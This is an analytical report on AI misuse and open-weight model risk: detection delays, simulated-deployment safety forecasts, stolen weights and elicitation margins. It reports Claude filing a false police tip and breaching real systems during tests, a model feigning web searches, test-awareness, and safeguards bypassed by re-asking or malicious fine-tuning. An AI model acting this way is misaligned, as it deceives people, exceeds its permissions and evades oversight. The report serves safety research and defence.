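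Companies had received a general warning about such attacks. In its September report, Anthropic listed prompt injection among the methods of opportunistic criminals. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that someone else's AI tool will read. The Binance attackers may or may not have used this method, but they had probably begun preparing by the time the warning came, less than two months before the theft.

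### A false tip in Anthropic's own records

A company can miss misbehaviour even when it has a complete record. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up tasks and carry them out on random web pages. One page, from the Philadelphia police, asked for information about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the form as if it were a witness and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, though the page did not contain one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

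Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reported that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude submitted it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. The tip was still in the website's records, but it had gone to spam and no investigator had received it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

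Anthropic published an account on October 9, along with other cases in which Claude had acted against the company's intentions. By then it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", and it was changing Claude's training. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal.

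Another set of incidents shows how a company can overlook incidents in its own files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers hacking tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed in July 2026. The scan left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting files for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

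Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other incident as serious. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months because nobody had looked in the right part of the records.

### Harm before detection

The timing condition needs a small change for these cases. Private misuse gives no public sign to count from, so we count both the time until someone notices (N) and the time until serious harm (H) from the start of the misuse.

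| Incident | Began | Noticed | Response | Made public | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with Claude Code | By June 2025 | June 2025 | Bans; work on a classifier under way by late August | Late August 2025 | At least 17 organisations affected |
| Espionage campaign | Before mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Bans over ten days; better classifiers | November 2025 | A handful of successful intrusions |
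| Influence campaigns | Before October 2026 | By October 8, 2026 | Bans | October 8, 2026 | False claims that drew official denials; nearly 100 articles |
| Binance theft | Months before the theft | Unclear | Investigations by Binance and the FBI | By November 2026 | $6.3 billion stolen |
| False police tip | July 18, 2026 | September 28, 2026 | Live internet access off by October 9 | October 9, 2026 | None known; the tip went to spam |

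In every case except the police tip, harm came before an effective response, so the timing condition failed. The police tip did no known damage, but only by luck. Detection (N) took 72 days and the response (R) took at most 11, while the tip could have started wasting police time the next morning if it had reached an investigator.

Harm tends to come first because a provider often learns to recognise a new kind of attack by seeing one. Once it has a good classifier for a method, it can block that method during the conversation, which reduces N and R to almost zero. The long delays affect methods the classifier has not learned, including those people discover after a model's release.

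Monitoring can still limit the number of victims. The espionage group got into only a handful of its roughly 30 targets. Some of the others may have escaped because Anthropic banned the group's accounts when it did, which only the provider could do.

Other defenders usually have to wait for the provider to publish. Anthropic disclosed the extortion case at least eight weeks after finding it, and the espionage campaign roughly seven to eleven weeks after detecting it. It told authorities and some partners about the espionage sooner, but a hospital or small software company that was not told could not prepare. The government may learn of incidents sooner in future. In October 2026 the White House ordered AI companies to report security incidents, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026).

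### The misuse that nobody reports

All these cases have a selection problem, because companies can report only the misuse they detect. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. That number would be the same whether Anthropic had caught 90% of such accounts and missed about 92, or caught 10% and missed about 7,500.

Published cases also make detection look faster than it is, because they leave out attacks that were never noticed. If a provider notices half of all attacks after ten days and never notices the rest, its published cases will show an average delay of ten days. A rise in the number of cases could come from more misuse or from better monitoring.

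The attackers in these reports may also differ from other attackers. Anthropic caught the espionage group because its activity was so sustained, and quieter groups are less likely to appear in the reports. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September 2026 examples are the most notable and novel it has found, rather than typical misuse. The examples show that serious attacks happen, but they are poor evidence of how common such attacks are or how much harm the average one does.

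Outside evidence can help companies detect misuse. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic described North Korean workers who used Claude to fraudulently get and keep remote jobs at technology companies. Anthropic found many of their accounts through other people's public reporting, and others through information that partners shared privately. Its own monitoring had apparently not found them all.

A provider could use evidence from outside investigators to estimate its detection rate. If investigators independently found 50 accounts that attackers had used, and the provider had already banned 40 of them, it would have some reason to think it catches about 80% of such accounts. The estimate would be too high if outsiders tend to find the same conspicuous attackers as the provider. A provider could also hire testers to stage harmless attacks without telling its monitoring team, and count how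 many the team notices.

### Testing the next model on old conversations

The records that help a provider catch misuse can also help it test its next model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a July 2026 paper from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took random conversations with a model already in use and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a newer model write the next reply. Software then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and counted the known kinds. The researchers used these counts as a forecast and compared them with what the new model did after release.

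The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. When a misbehaviour's rate changed by at least half between releases, the simulation usually predicted the direction correctly. In the categories where they could compare it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the tests were right 54% of the time.

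The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model, partly because many rates barely changed. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real software. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

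Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests. It labeled about 5% of real conversations as tests, and the rate for simulated conversations was much closer to that.

The method is poorly suited to the two hacking campaigns of 2025. The attackers in both used a coding agent, while the main forecasts left out OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, along with business accounts and customers who connect their own software to the model. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another model imitated the tools' responses. When that model had enough background information, a model acting as judge could hardly tell the imitated sessions from real ones. But employees' sessions are unlikely to contain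 many criminal attacks.

Simulations can also miss rare events. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including one. Researchers can improve the odds by choosing riskier conversations and correcting for that choice afterwards.

No such correction works for a technique that nobody has tried. Let w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on be the shares of conversations in which people use different techniques, and let m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on be how often the new model misbehaves in response to each. The overall rate of misbehaviour is

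w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + …

A simulation estimates how the new model responds, but it takes the share of conversations using each technique from old traffic. If nobody used the third technique in that traffic, w₃ is zero and the technique adds nothing to the forecast, even if it would work every time. If it does work every time and one conversation in 10,000 uses it after release, the true rate rises by 10 per 100,000, and the forecast includes none of that increase. A larger sample would not have helped, because none of the old conversations used the technique.

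Williams and colleagues make a similar point about new abilities that old conversations do not reveal, and recommend other kinds of testing for them. After a provider notices someone using a technique, it can replay the conversations involved with every later model and check that its filters catch them. This protects against later attempts to use the technique, but not the first.

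## Open-weight and stolen models, which cannot be watched or recalled

A provider can replay an attacker's technique against its next model only because the attacker's requests passed through its servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one, and runs it on their own computers sends the developer nothing, and the developer cannot take the copy back. In these cases, the optimist cannot assume that someone able to act on a capability gain will notice it, or that a response will arrive before serious harm.

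### What a developer gives up

Monitoring, classifiers and account bans all depend on controlling who uses a model. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, a developer loses these options permanently when it releases the weights. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily.

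In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance from other open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

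Some people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which could in principle watch for misuse. When researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack a web browser, no provider's safeguards stopped them, including those of Z.ai, the model's developer. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, and a criminal could do the same. If a host had blocked them, they could have switched to another or run the model themselves.

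With a downloaded model, the time until someone notices misuse (N) may depend on when a victim notices. The response also has to come from outside the model, such as a software company fixing the flaw being exploited.

### The stolen-weights objection

Roger's argument that a company would probably catch misusers covers only people who use the company's service. In the same 2024 discussion, another participant accepted much of his argument about misuse but raised the problem of theft. In this participant's example, testers do their best with a new model and find nothing alarming, so the company guards the weights lightly and North Korea immediately steals them. Two years later, elicitation has improved so much that the stolen copy is a substantial risk. The company would have protected the model far better if its tests had shown what the model would eventually be able to do.

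Two years is long enough for people to discover new capabilities in a stolen model. Anyone who had stolen GPT-3 at its release could have made it far better at multi-step arithmetic 20 months later, just by copying the worked examples from the paper by Wei and colleagues into its prompt.

The participant hoped that testers could forecast elicitation a few years ahead, but thought this would be hard to do without being wildly conservative. They also worried that a cheap new method could push a model past a red line after its release. The tentative reply to this second worry was that progress in elicitation would slow enough for a large safety margin to cover it. That reply could also apply to stolen models.

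Whether it works depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Let g be the gain from better elicitation in the first year after the theft, measured in months of ordinary model progress, and suppose each later year adds a fraction r of the gain from the year before. If r is less than 1, the total gain can never exceed

g + gr + gr² + … = g / (1 − r)

If the first year adds 6 months' worth of progress and each later year adds half as much as the one before, the total is 12 months, and a 12-month margin covers the stolen model forever. If each year adds 90% as much as the one before, the total is 60 months. If the gains don't shrink, no fixed margin is enough. Nobody has a good estimate of r, the ratio of each year's gain to the previous year's.

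A closed model that stays secure needs a much smaller margin. If the developer re-tests it every three months and can restrict it immediately, the margin only has to cover three months of gains, or about 1.5 months of progress at the first-year rate in this example.

Open-weight models have made the two-year version of the story less important. Both people in the exchange expected that companies would probably keep their best models closed, and in 2026 they do. But if open models trail them by six and a half months, then two years after a theft anyone can download a model about 17 months more advanced than the stolen one, so the thief's advantage lasts mainly for the first half year. It would last longer if the thief took a model the company had never released, or if developers stopped publishing strong open models.

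### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but not build a comparable model from scratch.

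The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to do as well as possible in two dangerous fields, using specialist questions and a web browser for biology, and 264 capture-the-flag exercises for hacking. In these exercises, an agent has to get into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

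OpenAI researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with the company's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High", the level at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. On four biology tests run by OpenAI, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In OpenAI's tests, it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

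The extra training barely helped with hacking. The score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks that took several steps to attack, every model failed every time unless it got hints. In biology, most of the gain had come from the model using a browser and no longer refusing requests, but gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks and rarely found anything useful for them online.

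Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. If anything, their comparison with other open models overstated the added risk, because they applied malicious fine-tuning only to gpt-oss.

They also acknowledged that they might have underestimated the ceiling. Their training set was fairly small and included no real zero-days. Their scaffolds were simple, and earlier studies had improved performance by letting an agent keep better track of its work and delegate parts of it. Other elicitation methods they tried for hacking added no more than four points. But a better scaffold might fix many of the failures they saw, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, much as restarting helped the agents that stopped early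 in Fulcrum's experiment.

An attacker could also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to bring its success rate on the professional set to 75%. That many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who had to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI gave a lot of weight to marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that of models people can already download. This makes sense for a single release, but Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could make open models dangerous without any obvious jump. If each of ten new models scores 3 points above the best open model before it, each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, though together they add 30 points. Small steps are supposed to give warning, but here they make it easier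 for every developer to keep releasing models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Optimists can also argue that if closed models acquire a dangerous skill first, their developers and government testers can find it, and defenders can prepare, before anyone can download a model that has it.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag on a general index of capability. For each open model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. The lag was 64 days when the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days, because Kimi was still the best open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

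*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a longer lag for hacking in October. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores on Epoch AI's hacking index. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The lag at its release was shorter, at about four or five months. Claude Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

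Other measurements of the lag vary a good deal. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two earlier estimates of the general lag. AISI compared models on short hacking tasks and on its simulated attacks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, estimates the lag from METR's time horizons. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

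| Measurement | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated 32-step attack | Just under 7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Time horizon | 4.4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 3 |
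| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

Developers may train, deliberately or by accident, on material that resembles public benchmark questions. Estimates from private benchmarks may therefore be closer to how far open models trail on unfamiliar work than the shorter estimates from public ones.

A lag of a few months can still mean a sizeable difference in capability. Mozilla estimates that closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks about 2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can.

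All these figures count from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That would give the companies more time to prepare, but it would help other defenders only if the companies told them.

### When better elicitation cancels the lag

The lags compare models that testers treated in roughly the same way, whereas an attacker may work much harder on an open model than anyone has worked on a closed one. Let L be the lag, Eₒ the gain from heavy elicitation of the open model and E꜀ the gain from whatever extra effort testers put into the closed one, all in months of model progress. The advance notice that closed models give is then

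L + E꜀ − Eₒ

Suppose L is 6.5 months, the middle of Barry's range, and heavy elicitation is worth nine months, the middle of the 6-to-12-month guess from the dispute over hidden overhang. If testers gave the closed model only ordinary tests, the notice is 6.5 + 0 − 9 = −2.5 months. The open model would then be 2.5 months beyond anything the closed model showed, so even a defender who had read every published test of closed models would be surprised.

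If testers pushed the closed model equally hard, the two gains cancel and the full 6.5 months of notice returns.

| Lag | Gain on open model | Gain on closed model | Advance notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | 9 months | None | −2.5 months |
| 6.5 months | 9 months | 4 months | 1.5 months |
| 6.5 months | 9 months | 9 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 9 months | None | −6 months |
| 3 months | 9 months | 9 months | 3 months |

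In doubting that open models would overtake closed ones in this way, Roger is in effect assuming that Eₒ − E꜀ is smaller than L. That assumption is riskier when L is three months. For hacking, the gain could be larger than nine months, since AISI's results suggested that a bigger token budget alone was worth about 13 months.

Heavy elicitation may help the open model less than the closed one. AISI gave both kinds of model up to 100 million tokens on its simulated corporate attack. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Its lag was longer there than on short tasks, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI also made no special effort to elicit more from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. In OpenAI's study, even the fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly failed to outperform o3.

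Extra computation on open models can be cheap, however. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One run with Opus 4.6 therefore cost as much as about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro was a much weaker attacker.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment with the open-weight model GLM-5.3. The model used fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but had not yet delivered to users to identify the flaws and build web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for each version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

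Experiments and preparation cost more than $100,000 before the method worked reliably, but after that each attack cost about $1,000. If an attacker shared such a setup, everyone else could start at the lower price. Similar spending on Chrome produced no successful attack.

In this case, results from closed models had provided a warning. Anthropic had reported in April that Mythos Preview could build exploits for Firefox flaws in large numbers, and had also shown that it could identify flaws from Windows updates. Firefox and Chrome had both moved to weekly updates by the time Epoch AI published. Ament and colleagues thought that might still be too slow, since GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

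### What open release gives defenders

Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, which outsiders cannot do with a model that a company keeps to itself. Within about three months of GLM-5.3's release, a US government testing centre, Anthropic, Epoch AI and the security company Irregular published assessments of its hacking skills. Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

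Such work can lead directly to a fix. The recent Firefox attacks also relied on an unpublished flaw. The Epoch AI researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on October 27, and this should make similar attacks harder. AISI notes that some safety research needs access to a model's weights, and its own staff do some of that research. Open release also lets many people look early for better ways to elicit a model's capabilities. By Christiano's reasoning, this should leave fewer easy gains to arrive all at once. Attackers can read the published results too, so Wallace and colleagues described their methods only in general terms and kept the fine-tuned weights private.

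The lag also gives defenders some time. Fasano and colleagues say that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. But patching was slower than finding flaws. More than two months after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, maintainers still had not patched most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Replacing cryptography takes years, so a few months' notice is far too little for that.

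Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks open models have been less dangerous than many people predicted. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. He had argued that GLM-5.3 reached the same threshold and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public evidence of much change. He expected such models to speed up existing problems rather than cause a sudden disaster, and noted that a working exploit is only one stage of an attack.

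A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October made him nervous about his view, though he largely stood by it. He doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes the software industry would have to make.

A month without reported attacks is weak evidence that an open model isn't being misused, because nobody can see most of its use and victims may take much longer than a month to discover a theft. But people would have noticed a collapse of public infrastructure, whichever model caused it. No such collapse had happened by the end of October, which counts against the most extreme forecasts but not against the possibility that criminals were already using GLM-5.3 for less visible attacks.
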